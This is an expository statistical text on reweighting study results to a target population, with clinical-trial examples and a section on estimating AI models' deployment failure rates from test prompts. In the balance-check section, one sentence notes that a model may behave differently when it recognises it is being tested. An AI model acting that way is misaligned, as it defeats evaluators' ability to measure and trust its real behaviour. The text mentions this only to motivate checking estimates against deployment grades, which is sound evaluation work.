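Rare outcomes need larger samples, because an estimate of 0.1% is useless if its error is also 0.1%. For these outcomes, Chatterjee and Diaconis restrict the target to cases in which the event occurs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) analyzes this version further. Suppose a failure occurs once in 1,000 target cases, always on a kind of case that is five times as common in the target as in the source. The threshold is then 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 source records. The failure occurs only once in 5,000 source cases, so a much smaller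 sample would probably contain no failures to weight.

Estimated standard errors may not show that the sample is too small. Chatterjee and Diaconis ran a simulation in which each draw from the source was 100 flips of a fair coin, and the target was 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They used the weights to estimate a quantity whose true value was 1. As the sample grew to a million draws, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small even when the estimate was far off. The large weights belong to draws with about 70 heads, which a fair coin rarely produces. Until some of these draws appear, all the weights in the sample are small, and so is the estimated error.

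One suggested check is the share of the total weight that the largest weight is expected to have. A large share is a warning, but the share can be small even when the sample misses much of the target. Suppose the source is spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of case, while half of the target consists of a single kind and the rest is spread evenly over the others. A source sample of 100 will almost certainly miss that single kind. The 100 weights will then all be equal, so the effective sample size will be 100, the maximum, even though half of the target is missing. The weights will average about 0.5 instead of 1, but the Hájek estimator divides by their sum, which hides the discrepancy. The analyst therefore has to compare the covariates of the two samples directly.

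### Conflicting indirect comparisons

When overlap is poor, the choice of target population can determine the result. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (Fang and He, 2026) uses hypothetical data to show how two companies' matching-adjusted indirect comparisons can conflict. The data cover two drugs, each tested against the same control treatment, and the table shows the percentage of patients who survive.

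| Population | Drug A | Drug B | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Non-Black patients | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Drug A's trial (one-third Black) | 43% | 53% | 20% |
| Drug B's trial (two-thirds Black) | 67% | 57% | 30% |
| Equal mix | 55% | 55% | 25% |

Drug A's maker weights its trial patients to resemble those in drug B's trial and finds that drug A is better. Drug B's maker does the reverse and finds that drug B is better. Both are right about the population they weighted toward.

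Fang and He then simulated two trials of 600 patients each, with three covariates that differed considerably between the trials. Higher outcomes were better.

| Target population | Average estimate, A minus B | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug B's trial | 0.358 | 0.430 | 50 of 600 |
| Drug A's trial | −0.420 | 0.485 | 62 of 600 |
| Overlap population | −0.006 | 0.208 | about 272 of 600 in each trial |

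The first analysis favored drug A and the second favored drug B in 64.8% of 1,000 runs. In most of these conflicts, the two results would not both have been statistically significant, because the standard errors are larger than the effects. The effective sample sizes of 50 and 62 are probably too high, because a sample of 600 often lacks the unusual patients who would have the largest weights. The large-sample formula gives about 25 for each trial.

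Fang and He propose that an arbitrator, such as the agency assessing the drugs, should make both companies use the same target. They recommend the overlap population, in which the hypothetical drugs are equally good. A shared target removes the contradiction, but it doesn't make an equal mix the right target. A health service whose patients were one-third Black would still do better with drug B, and one that could choose a drug for each patient would do even better by using both.

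### Changing the target: trimming and overlap weights

Trimming drops the records without good counterparts, which may leave few records when there are many covariates. With 100 covariates in the normal example, the best classifier correctly identifies which population a record came from 99.4% of the time. A bound from D'Amour and colleagues then implies that keeping only records with at least a 10% chance of belonging to each population would retain at most 6% of the data.

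*Overlap weights* reduce the influence of such cases gradually. Each record's weight is its estimated probability of belonging to the *other* population, so no weight can exceed 1. Both weighted samples represent a population concentrated where the two original populations overlap. In the earlier example, with 100 external controls and 200 trial patients, the weights are 0.56 for mild controls and 0.83 for severe ones. The effective sample size is 97 instead of 64, but the estimated recovery rate is 49% instead of 40%, because only 27% of the weighted population has severe disease, compared with half of the trial's patients.

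Like trimming, overlap weights change the estimand unless the effect is the same for everyone. Trimming can leave a group that is easy to describe, and *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (Li, 2026) mentions a recent method that uses a decision tree to find one. An overlap population is harder to describe, because people count toward it by different amounts and its makeup depends on both samples.

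### Extrapolating with an outcome model

An outcome model can predict outcomes for cases that the source lacks. Suppose an outcome occurs in 10%, 30% and 50% of source records at $X=0$, 1 and 2, and the whole target has $X=3$. A straight line predicts 70%, but a curve that levels off at 50% fits the source equally well. No source data can show which is right at $X=3$. A doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because it has no similar source records with which to correct the model. Filling a gap between ages 54 and 56 with a smooth curve is usually much safer than extending the curve to age 90.

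Li's method guides the extrapolation with rough measurements of outcomes in the target population. The paper applies it to field experiments on whether rotating crops raises corn yields in the US Midwest. The experiments took place at 11 locations, none in Indiana or Michigan, but satellite estimates of yields cover the whole region. The method estimates the effect of rotation from the satellite data, uses linear regression to correct those estimates to match the experiments, and averages the corrected effects over the region.

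This gives the original average effect if the correction found at the experimental sites also holds elsewhere. Li proves that a wrong correction still yields a weighted average of true effects, but the proof assumes overlap. For Indiana and Michigan, the estimate depends on whether the satellite data have the same biases there as at the 11 sites.

### Moving only some covariates

*Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (Barnard, Huling and Wolfson, 2025) keeps the original target only for the covariates that allow it. Its weights balance every chosen covariate between the treated and control groups, but both groups can differ from the target on the remaining covariates, by whatever amount keeps the weights most even.

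Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death more for women than for men, by amounts that don't depend on age, and the target population is much older than the trial's patients. The analyst matches the share of women to the target, but balances age only between the treated and control groups. The estimated effect is still right for the target, because age raises the risk equally in both groups and so cancels when they are compared. If the drug works less well in older patients, the estimate applies to a population younger than the target.

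The method therefore recovers the original estimand if the covariates matched to the target include all the effect modifiers, or if the model of treatment that the weights imply is correct. Approximate balance on all covariates does not guarantee this, because it allows the treated and control groups to differ from each other. In one simulated example where exact balance was impossible, approximate weights moved the control group's average for one covariate further from the target than it was without weights.

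Partial retargeting is less useful for estimating a single average, such as a death rate or a model's failure rate. There is no second group with the same error to cancel it out, so every covariate that predicts the outcome has to match the target.

### Bounds

An analyst who is unwilling to change the target or trust a model can report a range for the target rate. If a share $p$ of the target has no counterpart in the source, and a yes/no outcome occurs at rate $\mu$ in the rest, then the target rate lies between $(1-p)\mu$ and $(1-p)\mu+p$. With 10% of the target missing and a rate of 5% in the rest, the range is 4.5% to 14.5%. If the test set of coding and medical prompts had contained no medical prompts, which make up 70% of real use, the 2% rate on coding prompts would give a range of 0.6% to 70.6%.

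Outside knowledge can narrow the range. *Improve Sensitivity Analysis Synthesizing Randomized Clinical Trials With Limited Overlap* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) combines a trial with an observational study that includes the patients the trial excluded. The method carries the trial's result over to eligible patients, uses the observational study to bound the effect for excluded patients, and averages the two, weighted by the number of patients in each group. If 80% of patients are eligible and benefit by 10 percentage points, and the effect on the others is between a 5-point harm and a 15-point benefit, the average benefit is between 7 and 11 points.

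The bounds for excluded patients depend on how much hidden confounding the analyst allows for in the observational study. Jiang and colleagues prove that adding the trial gives tighter bounds than the observational study alone, under a condition on how the allowance for the whole population relates to the allowances for its two parts. The analyst still has to choose the allowance for the excluded patients without trial data to check it against.

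## What weights cannot correct: outcomes that differ at the same covariates

The weighted average can be wrong when outcomes differ between the source and target at the same recorded covariates (conditional shift). This can happen even if the source contains every kind of target case and the weights balance every recorded covariate. To measure the error, the analyst needs some outcomes from the target. The analyst can then split the difference in average outcomes between the two populations into a part that the recorded covariates explain and a part that they don't.

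### Splitting the gap

In the earlier example, 52% of the 100 external controls recovered, and weighting them to match the trial's mix of mild and severe disease lowered the figure to 40%. Suppose 100 of the trial's 200 patients received the control treatment, half of them with severe disease, and 34% recovered. The gap between the two control groups is then

$$\underbrace{52-34}_{\text{total: }18}=\underbrace{(52-40)}_{\text{explained: }12}+\underbrace{(40-34)}_{\text{remainder: }6}.$$

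The external patients' milder disease explains 12 points. The other 6 come from differences in outcomes between patients with the same recorded severity. Social scientists have split disparities between groups in a similar way since Kitagawa's work in 1955, as Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler note in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023).

Unrecorded patient characteristics are only one possible cause of the remainder. Degtiar and Rose list four ways in which a study can differ from its target: the people, the setting, the treatment (its dosage or the training of staff, for example) and the measurement of outcomes. Most methods for applying a study's results to a target address only the people. The remainder also includes errors in the weights and chance variation. With samples this small, its standard error is about 7 points, so a difference of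 6 points could easily be noise. Ten times as many patients in both groups would reduce the standard error to about 2 points.

The split also depends on which group the analyst reweights. Severe patients make up half of the trial but a fifth of the external group. Suppose they recover 8% of the time in the trial and 20% outside it, while mild patients recover 60% of the time in both groups. The trial's average is still 34%, and weighting the external controls to match the trial still leaves 6 points unexplained. Weighting the trial's controls to match the external group instead raises their recovery rate to 49.6% and leaves only 2.4 points unexplained, because severe patients, the only ones whose outcomes differ, then count for less. For a conclusion about the trial's patients, the relevant error is 6 points.

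### Comparing outcomes where both populations have data

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two populations. They compare outcomes in a third one, concentrated on covariate values common to both:

$$p_C(x)\propto\frac{p_S(x)\,p_T(x)}{p_S(x)+p_T(x)}.$$

This is an overlap population, so the analyst can reach it with overlap weights, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples.

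The method explains why a predictive model does worse in the target. Let $R_S(x)$ and $R_T(x)$ be the model's average loss at covariates $x$ in the two populations. The rise in loss is then

$$\{\mathbb{E}_C[R_S]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_S]\}+\mathbb{E}_C[R_T-R_S]+\{\mathbb{E}_T[R_T]-\mathbb{E}_C[R_T]\}.$$

The middle term is the conditional shift, because it changes the loss at given covariates while holding the mix of covariates fixed. The outer terms change only the mix.

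In one case study, researchers trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

| Change | Accuracy lost (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia's covariates to the common population | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| West Virginia's error rates to Maryland's, at the same covariates | 6.29 | 0.97 |
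| Common population to Maryland's covariates | 1.35 | 0.68 |

About three-quarters of the loss came from conditional shift, so reweighting the West Virginia data would have recovered little of it. The shift arose because the researchers had deliberately left education out of the model. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it. A new model trained on West Virginia data with education included was 70% accurate in Maryland.

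Adding education as a covariate let weights correct a difference that they could not correct before. These researchers already knew which covariate was missing, but in practice the analyst has to guess. The method also needs enough outcomes from the target to measure the model's errors there, though fewer than training a new model would require.

### How much covariates explain in practice

*Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) measured how much differences between participants explained the variation in effects across 59 sites of US welfare-to-work experiments from 1988 to 1994. The sites randomly assigned 69,399 people either to a job training program or to a group barred from it, so each site had its own estimate of how much the program raised employment two years later. The paper weighted every site to the same mix of 23 covariates, including past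 earnings, number of children and high school completion. If differences between participants had caused the differences between sites, the weighted effects should have been much more alike than the unweighted ones.

Weighting reduced the estimated standard deviation of the true site effects only slightly, from 6.0 percentage points to 5.7. By this measure, the covariates explain $1-(5.7/6.0)^2$, or just under 10%, of the variance between sites. Lu and colleagues conclude that other factors, such as features of the sites themselves, mostly drive the differences.

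The 10% figure is imprecise, however. The 95% interval for the standard deviation after weighting runs from 3.6 to 8.3 points. At the low end, the covariates would explain 64% of the original variance, while at the high end, weighting would have made the sites less alike. Weighting also reduced the median effective sample size from 729 to 181, and one site's fell to 18. About a fifth of the original covariate imbalance remained after weighting.

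When a behavioral experiment fails to replicate, researchers often suggest that the replication's participants differed from the original ones. One team pointed to a higher number of women in its sample, and another to a higher median age. Jin and colleagues tested such explanations by weighting the replication's participants to resemble the original ones and measuring how much this narrowed the gap between the two studies' effects. They also tried matching intermediate responses to the treatment. Both adjustments often explained little of the gap. In some cases the data were too noisy to show much either way, but in others there was strong evidence that unrecorded effect modifiers mattered.

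Other studies are more favorable to adjustment. *Assessing Methods for Generalizing Experimental Impact Estimates to Target Populations* (Kern, Stuart and colleagues, 2016) used a multisite experiment to test how well results from some sites predict the effects at others. Flexible outcome models did best, and linear regression did nearly as well. Kern and colleagues conclude that flexible models can help generalize results, but that even the best methods rely on strong assumptions. In their simulations, every method performed poorly when outcomes differed between populations at the same covariates.

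Covariates also explained more than half of the gap in dementia rates between the two Alzheimer's cohorts. They included cognitive test scores, which strongly predict dementia. The recorded covariates may have explained so little in the welfare and behavioral studies because those studies were about treatment effects, and researchers usually know less about what changes the size of an effect than about what predicts an outcome.

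### When measured shift predicts hidden shift

Covariates that explain little of a gap can still help predict its size. In *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler analyzed 680 studies from two large replication projects, covering 25 hypotheses and 65 sites. For each hypothesis, they used the full data from one site and only the covariates from another to predict the second site's result, then checked how often the actual result fell inside the prediction interval.

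Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained the actual result less often than they should have, and so did intervals that corrected for covariate shift. Reweighting had therefore not removed enough of the difference between sites to make the intervals reliable.

The researchers then compared the sizes of the covariate shift and the conditional shift, after standardizing each by how much the relevant quantity varies between individuals. On this scale, the covariate shift was often at least as large as the conditional shift. An analyst who can measure only the covariate shift could therefore use it as a rough upper limit on the conditional shift.

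Standardizing matters because covariates often predict only a small part of an outcome. Suppose an outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the covariates explain 1% of its variance. The predicted part then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the rest has one of about 1. If moving to another site shifts both parts by 0.2 of their own standard deviations, the average outcome changes by 0.02 through the covariates and by about 0.2 through everything else. Reweighting would correct less than a tenth of the total change, even though the standardized shift in the predicted part was an accurate guide to the standardized shift in the rest.

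*Beyond Reweighting* uses this relationship to widen the prediction intervals, which makes them reliable without assuming the worst possible shift. The limit can still be loose. Among the 100 external controls, the recovery rate predicted from severity has a standard deviation of 16 points, so the 12-point covariate shift is 0.75 standard deviations. The variation that severity doesn't predict has a standard deviation of about 47 points, so a shift of 0.75 standard deviations there would be 35 points. The actual remainder is 6 points.

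The pattern comes from behavioral studies repeated at many sites, where it held often but not always. The researchers connect it to a model in which populations differ through many small random changes that affect recorded and unrecorded characteristics alike. It may not hold when someone has chosen the populations deliberately. For example, a company that selects external controls by the trial's entry criteria makes the measured covariates more similar, but the patients may still differ just as much in unrecorded ways. If so, a small covariate shift would be a misleading sign that the populations are similar.

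### How strong an unrecorded covariate would have to be

Without target outcomes, an analyst can't measure the remainder but can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Statisticians call this a *sensitivity analysis*. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, develop one for a trial's treatment effect. If an unrecorded covariate $U$ changes the effect linearly, then

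$$\text{true effect}-\text{adjusted estimate}=\beta\times\Delta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the change in the treatment effect for each unit of $U$, and $\Delta$ is the average of $U$ in the target minus its average in the trial, among people with the same recorded covariates. Suppose the adjusted estimate is a benefit of 5 points on a symptom scale. If frail patients benefit 10 points less than others, and frailty is 30 percentage points more common in the target, the true benefit is 5 − 10 × 0.3 = 2 points. The benefit would be zero if frailty were 50 percentage points more common.

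The same arithmetic applies to external controls if $\beta$ is the covariate's effect on the outcome itself. Suppose the recovery rate is 30 percentage points lower for patients whose earlier treatment failed than for others with the same severity. If such patients are 20 percentage points more common in the trial than among the external controls, that imbalance accounts for the whole 6-point remainder.

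Sometimes the trial recorded the covariate but the target data did not, as when CALGB 9633 recorded performance status and the cancer registry did not. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) addresses this case. The analyst can estimate $\beta$ from the trial and try a range of plausible values for the covariate's average in the target.

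A covariate that nobody recorded has no natural units, so Asiaee and colleagues replace $\beta$ and $\Delta$ with two proportions. After accounting for the recorded covariates, $R^2_\tau$ is the share of the remaining variation in treatment effects that $U$ explains, and $R^2_M$ is the share of the remaining variation in trial membership that it explains. If the imbalance in $U$ is the same at all covariate values, the bias is at most

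$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{R^2_\tau\,R^2_M}{v}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the remaining variation in effects and $v$ is the remaining variance of membership, coded as 1 for the trial and 0 for the target.

Setting the bias equal to the estimate gives the *robustness value*, the smallest product $R^2_\tau R^2_M$ that could reduce the effect to zero. With an estimate of 5, $\sigma=10$ and $v=0.16$, the robustness value is 0.16 × (5/10)² = 0.04. A hidden covariate that explained 20% of each kind of remaining variation would be just strong enough to reduce the effect to zero.

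To judge whether that is plausible, the analyst treats a recorded covariate as if it were missing and calculates its product in the same way. In an illustration by Asiaee and colleagues, the robustness value is also 0.04, and the strongest recorded modifier, age, has a product of 0.02, so they describe the hidden covariate needed to reverse the conclusion as twice as strong as age. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because age could reach 0.02 by explaining 14% of each kind of variation, and the hidden covariate would need to explain only 20% of each.

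Such a covariate may exist even when the robustness value is high. The benchmarks can also mislead if the recorded covariates are all weak. In the census example, an analyst without education data would have had no benchmark as important as education.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment, so $\sigma$ can't be estimated without further assumptions. Doubling $\sigma$ to 20 would cut the robustness value from 0.04 to 0.01. It would also shrink age's share of the variation in effects by roughly the same factor, so the comparison with age depends less on $\sigma$ than the robustness value does.

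Whether the resulting range contains the true effect depends on the limits the analyst chooses. In one of the paper's simulations, the range allowing for bias never contained the true effect when the assumed limit on $\beta$ was too low, and always contained it once the limit reached the true value of $\beta$.

### Why balance is not a test

After weighting, exactly half of the external controls in the example have severe disease, the same share as in the trial. They would pass any balance check on severity, but their recovery rate would still be 6 points too high. A balance check uses only covariates, so outcomes can't affect its result. For the same reason, balancing the topics of test prompts can't reveal whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

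Cai and colleagues found a case where making the populations look alike reduced one source of lost accuracy but increased another. They studied models that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onward. One model learned to represent images by features that looked similar in both periods. Compared with ordinary training, this cut the accuracy lost to differences in the mix of features from about 7.4 points to 1.7. But the accuracy lost between images with the same features rose from zero to 5.3 points, and the model was no more accurate on the newer images.

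Outcomes from the target can test the assumption directly, as concurrent controls do when a hybrid trial borrows selectively. Even a modest number of them can expose a large error. In the example of coding and medical prompts, the weighted test results predicted a 7.6% failure rate in real use. If that prediction is right, evaluators who grade 200 randomly chosen real answers should find about 15 failures, and would rarely find fewer than 8 or more than 23 by chance. Thirty failures would be strong evidence that the prediction was too low.

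A sample of 200 could not reliably distinguish 7.6% from 9%, so passing this check rules out only large errors. The evaluators should also compare the observed and expected failure rates separately for coding and medical prompts. A model that did worse than expected on one subject and better on the other could still fail 7.6% of the time overall, and the prediction would be wrong once users changed the mix of subjects.

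## Reweighting an AI evaluation to match deployment

An AI evaluator can use the trial statisticians' method to estimate how often a fixed model fails in deployment, with test prompts as the source and users' prompts as the target. The procedure has six steps:

1. Define the deployment population and the period it covers.
2. Draw a random sample of its inputs, which need no grades.
3. Choose features that predict failure, and record them for both the test prompts and the deployment inputs.
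4. Compute weights that make the test prompts match the deployment inputs on those features.
5. Estimate the weighted failure rate and its uncertainty.
6. Grade the model's answers to a small random sample of deployment inputs, and compare the result with the estimate.

The definition in the first step has to specify what counts as one unit. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) tracks harmful posts on Pinterest by their share of each day's views, because one post may get many views and another none. Someone evaluating a chatbot must similarly choose between counting prompts and counting users. Suppose a tenth of users send half of all prompts, and the model fails on 2% of their prompts and 8% of everyone else's. The failure rate is 5% per prompt but 7.4% when averaged across users.

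The period the prompts come from matters because users' prompts change after a model's release. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes training 81 models on real user prompts to study how such changes affect performance. Weights based on March's prompts give an estimate of the failure rate in March, which may differ from the rate in June.

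The most useful features are prediction error modifiers (covariates with which the model's error rate varies) whose frequency differs between the test and deployment. Examples are a prompt's subject, language and length. If running the model is easy and only grading takes a lot of work, the evaluator can also use features of the answers, such as the model's confidence, because these are available before grading. Leaving out an important feature can cause a conditional shift. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds a language model's performance in a new population based on how strong the omitted variables could be.

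### A test with three kinds of prompt

Suppose a test set has 1,000 prompts in three categories.

| | Coding | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 700 | 280 | 20 |
| Failures | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Share of deployment | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Weight per prompt | 0.43 | 1.79 | 10 |
| Contribution to the weighted rate (points) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The raw failure rate is 3.0%, and the weighted rate is 5.1%. The effective sample size is about 331.

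With a few categories, the evaluator can calculate the variance of the weighted rate directly:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\sum_k \frac{s_k^2\,f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k},$$

where $s_k$ is a category's share of deployment, $f_k$ its failure rate and $n_k$ its number of test prompts. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 2.2% to 8.0%. The effective sample size would suggest a standard error of only 1.2 points. It is too optimistic here because the medical prompts have both the largest weights and the most variable outcomes.

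The 20 medical prompts account for 80% of the variance. One more medical failure would raise the estimate by 1 percentage point, compared with 0.04 points for one more coding failure. The interval above is doubtful because the normal approximation is poor with only two medical failures. An exact 95% interval for the medical failure rate runs from about 1% to 32%.

The calculated standard error can also be smallest when the estimate is furthest from the truth. If the true medical failure rate is 10%, a sample of 20 has about a one in eight chance of containing no failures. In that case, the estimate would be 3.1%, and the calculated standard error would fall to 0.7 points.

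Uncertainty about the deployment mix matters much less. Estimating the three shares from 500 ungraded deployment prompts would add only about 0.1 points of standard error, which barely changes the total.

Grading 180 more medical prompts would cut the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.8. These prompts should come from deployment if possible, since medical prompts written for a test may be easier or harder than the ones users send.

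A random sample of about 215 graded deployment prompts would be as precise as the 1,000 reweighted test prompts, and it wouldn't require stable outcomes. Reweighting is therefore most useful when the test grades already exist and deployment grades are hard to get. Having few deployment grades also limits what the sixth step can detect. If the evaluator grades 200 deployment answers, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap of up to about 4 points could be due to chance.

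### Evidence from medical prediction models

Biostatisticians have tested this kind of reweighting on models that predict patients' outcomes. They average the model's loss, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual outcomes.

In the simulation by Steingrimsson and colleagues, a correctly specified model had a squared error of 45.8 in the target population. The unweighted estimate from the source data was 22.5, while the weighted estimate averaged 45.8. The unweighted error could also rank models incorrectly. The researchers fitted two straight-line models to curved data, one with importance weights and one without. The model fitted without weights had the lower error on the source data (34.5 against 43.6) but the higher error in the target population (66.3 against 58.0). The weighted estimates of target error, 66.3 and 57.9, ranked the two models correctly.

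These weights came from a correctly specified membership model. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when that model is wrong, and compares weighting with two alternatives. The first averages an outcome model's predicted losses over the target records. The second is the doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with the outcome model, using losses in place of outcomes.

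The researchers simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 records and ten covariates. The wrong models left out squared terms. The table shows each estimator's average bias as a percentage of the true loss, and its standard deviation relative to that of the unweighted estimate.

| Estimator | Bias | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | −12% | 1.00 |
| Weighting, correct model | 0.1% | 1.27 |
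| Weighting, wrong model | −2.9% | 1.17 |
| Outcome model, correct | 0.1% | 1.14 |
| Outcome model, wrong | −9.4% | 0.92 |
| Doubly robust, both correct | 0.0% | 1.20 |
| Doubly robust, only weights wrong | 0.1% | 1.15 |
| Doubly robust, only outcome model wrong | −0.2% | 1.19 |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | −6.4% | 1.06 |
| Doubly robust, flexible models | −1.1% | 1.33 |

The doubly robust estimator did well when at least one model was correct, but when both were wrong, it had more than twice the bias of weighting with the same wrong membership model. Using flexible models for both removed most of the bias, and the analyst didn't need to know which terms to include, but the estimates varied more.

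Morrison and colleagues then evaluated a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source was the scanning arm of the National Lung Screening Trial, with 25,825 participants. The target was all Americans who met the trial's entry criteria, represented by 189 people in a national health survey. About 36% of the target population had not finished high school, compared with 6% of the trial's participants. Weighting gave an estimated squared error of 0.052 in the target population, and the outcome model and doubly robust estimator both gave 0.049. All three estimates were substantially higher than the unweighted one. The standard error was 0.0075 for weighting, 0.0067 for the doubly robust estimator and 0.0049 for the outcome model.

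The survey did not follow people to see who developed cancer, so nobody knows which estimate was closest. The researchers therefore ran another test with known outcomes. They split the trial's own participants into artificial source and target groups with different covariates, and estimated a model's error in predicting positive scans. The unweighted estimate was off by 11%, while all three adjusted estimates were within 1% of the true figure on average. But the researchers created the difference between the groups using covariates they then adjusted for, so the test could not show how well the methods work when the groups differ in unmeasured ways.

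In the example with three kinds of prompt, all three methods give 5.1% if the outcome model estimates a separate failure rate for each kind. Their results differ when there are too many features to estimate a rate for every combination. An outcome model can then reduce the noise from large weights, but it may get the pattern of failures wrong.

### Deployment-weighted scores with cheap signals

The deployment-weighted score that Zhang and colleagues derive adds cheap measurements to the weighted average. Their method grades only a random subset of a benchmark's items, but collects signals such as a judge model's score and the tested model's own stated confidence on every item. The score is

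$$\bar Y^{\,w}_{\text{graded}}-\hat\beta^\top\big(\bar J^{\,w}_{\text{graded}}-\bar J^{\,w}_{\text{all}}\big),$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer, $J$ is the list of cheap signals, and $w$ marks averages that use the deployment weights. If the graded items happen to have a weighted judge score of 0.80 while the whole benchmark has 0.76, the graded items were probably easier than average. With a coefficient of 0.5, the correction lowers the accuracy estimate by 2 points.

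The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because the method uses only the difference between its average scores on the two sets of items. A consistent bias cancels. In large samples, the correction multiplies the variance by

$$1-(1-\pi)R^2,$$

where $\pi$ is the graded share and $R^2$ measures how well the signals predict correctness after weighting. With 100 of 500 items graded and an $R^2$ of 0.5, the factor is 0.6, so 100 grades are worth about 167. The factor can't fall below $\pi$, which means that cheap signals can never do better than grading the whole benchmark. In the three-category example, the evaluator has already graded all 1,000 prompts, so a judge model could not reduce the 1.5-point standard error.

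Zhang and colleagues' experiments cover only their related method, which estimates accuracy for each level of difficulty or a similar feature. For each of three models on each of eight 500-item benchmarks, they graded 50, 100 or 200 items, drawing 100 random samples of each size. On average, the method's mean squared error was 5.5 times smaller than that of an estimate from the grades alone. The best competing method's error was 2.6 times smaller. The gain for a deployment-weighted score could be smaller, especially if the signals predict poorly on the items with the largest weights.

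### Matching on categories or on text embeddings

Labeled categories make it easy to see that 20 medical prompts represent a fifth of deployment in the example, but they can hide important differences within a category. Suppose half of the medical test prompts ask about drug doses, where the model fails 16% of the time, and half ask for general advice, where it fails 4% of the time. If 90% of medical prompts in deployment are about doses, the medical failure rate there is 14.8% instead of 10%, and the overall rate is about 6.1% instead of 5.1%.

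A *text embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, can capture such distinctions without anyone naming them. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to predict models' performance on one programming benchmark from their results on another. They modeled the distribution of each benchmark's embeddings, divided one density by the other to get weights, and capped the largest weights. Across four CodeLlama models and nine benchmarks, the average error was 1.1% for code correctness scores and 2.15% for the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

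These errors are small, but an unweighted average would have done well too if scores were similar across the benchmarks. Prompts from a programming benchmark are also probably more like another benchmark's prompts than like users' messages.

Reweighting is harder when the two populations differ a lot. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates weights by training a classifier to tell the two populations' embeddings apart. According to the paper, common embeddings have 384 to 1,024 dimensions, and the estimated weights can become highly unbalanced when the difference is large. The paper uses the weights to build sets of answers meant to include a correct one, but with few graded prompts these sets can grow to include every possible answer.

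Embeddings also capture differences that may not matter. A classifier could recognize test prompts by their tidy punctuation and users' prompts by their typos. The weights would then become extreme and make the estimate less precise, even if typos had no effect on the failure rate.

Reducing the embedding to a few features is a reasonable compromise. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a low-dimensional summary or a set of groups in advance, since their theory does not cover smoothing over the full embedding. An evaluator could also train a model to predict failure from the embedding and match on the predicted risk, but with only 30 failures, the predictions would be crude. Categories are the better starting point for a test this small, with embeddings used to look for differences within them.

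### Sampling from deployment with known probabilities

An evaluator with access to deployment inputs can avoid estimating weights by choosing how likely each input is to enter the test. If input $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of selection from a population of $N$ inputs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{Y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is now 1 for a failure. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator with probabilities that the evaluator knows exactly. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, recommend this kind of sampling for AI evaluation in general.

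The evaluator can still give risky kinds of prompt a higher chance of selection. The table compares three ways to allocate 1,000 grades in the three-category example, assuming the same failure rates throughout.

| Prompts graded (coding / writing / medical) | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Standard error, overall | Standard error, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing test: 700 / 280 / 20 | 10 | 331 | 1.50 points | 6.7 points |
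| Same mix as deployment: 300 / 500 / 200 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.69 points | 2.1 points |
| More medical: 200 / 450 / 350 | 1.5 | 893 | 0.67 points | 1.6 points |

Most of the improvement comes from drawing enough medical prompts. Oversampling them further hardly changes the overall standard error, but it gives a better estimate of the medical failure rate.

Oversampling helps the overall estimate more when failures are rare and concentrated. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of deployment prompts as risky, and the model fails on 20% of flagged prompts and 0.1% of the others. The overall failure rate is 0.3%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about 3 failures and give a standard error of 0.17 points. A sample of 110 flagged and 890 unflagged prompts would contain about 23 failures and give a standard error of 0.11 points, which would otherwise take a random sample of about 2,400. Drawing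 500 of each would find about 100 failures, but the standard error would be 0.14 points because fewer of the graded prompts would come from the unflagged 99%.

The weights in these designs stay small because the evaluator chooses the mix of test prompts. If at least a share $\alpha$ of the test follows the deployment mix, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. For example, if half of the test follows the deployment mix, no weight can exceed 2, however heavily the other half concentrates on risky prompts.

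The classifier can also be wrong without biasing the estimate, though its errors can make the estimate less precise. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased however the inputs are grouped and the grades are allocated, as long as the evaluator draws at random within each group and takes at least one input from each.

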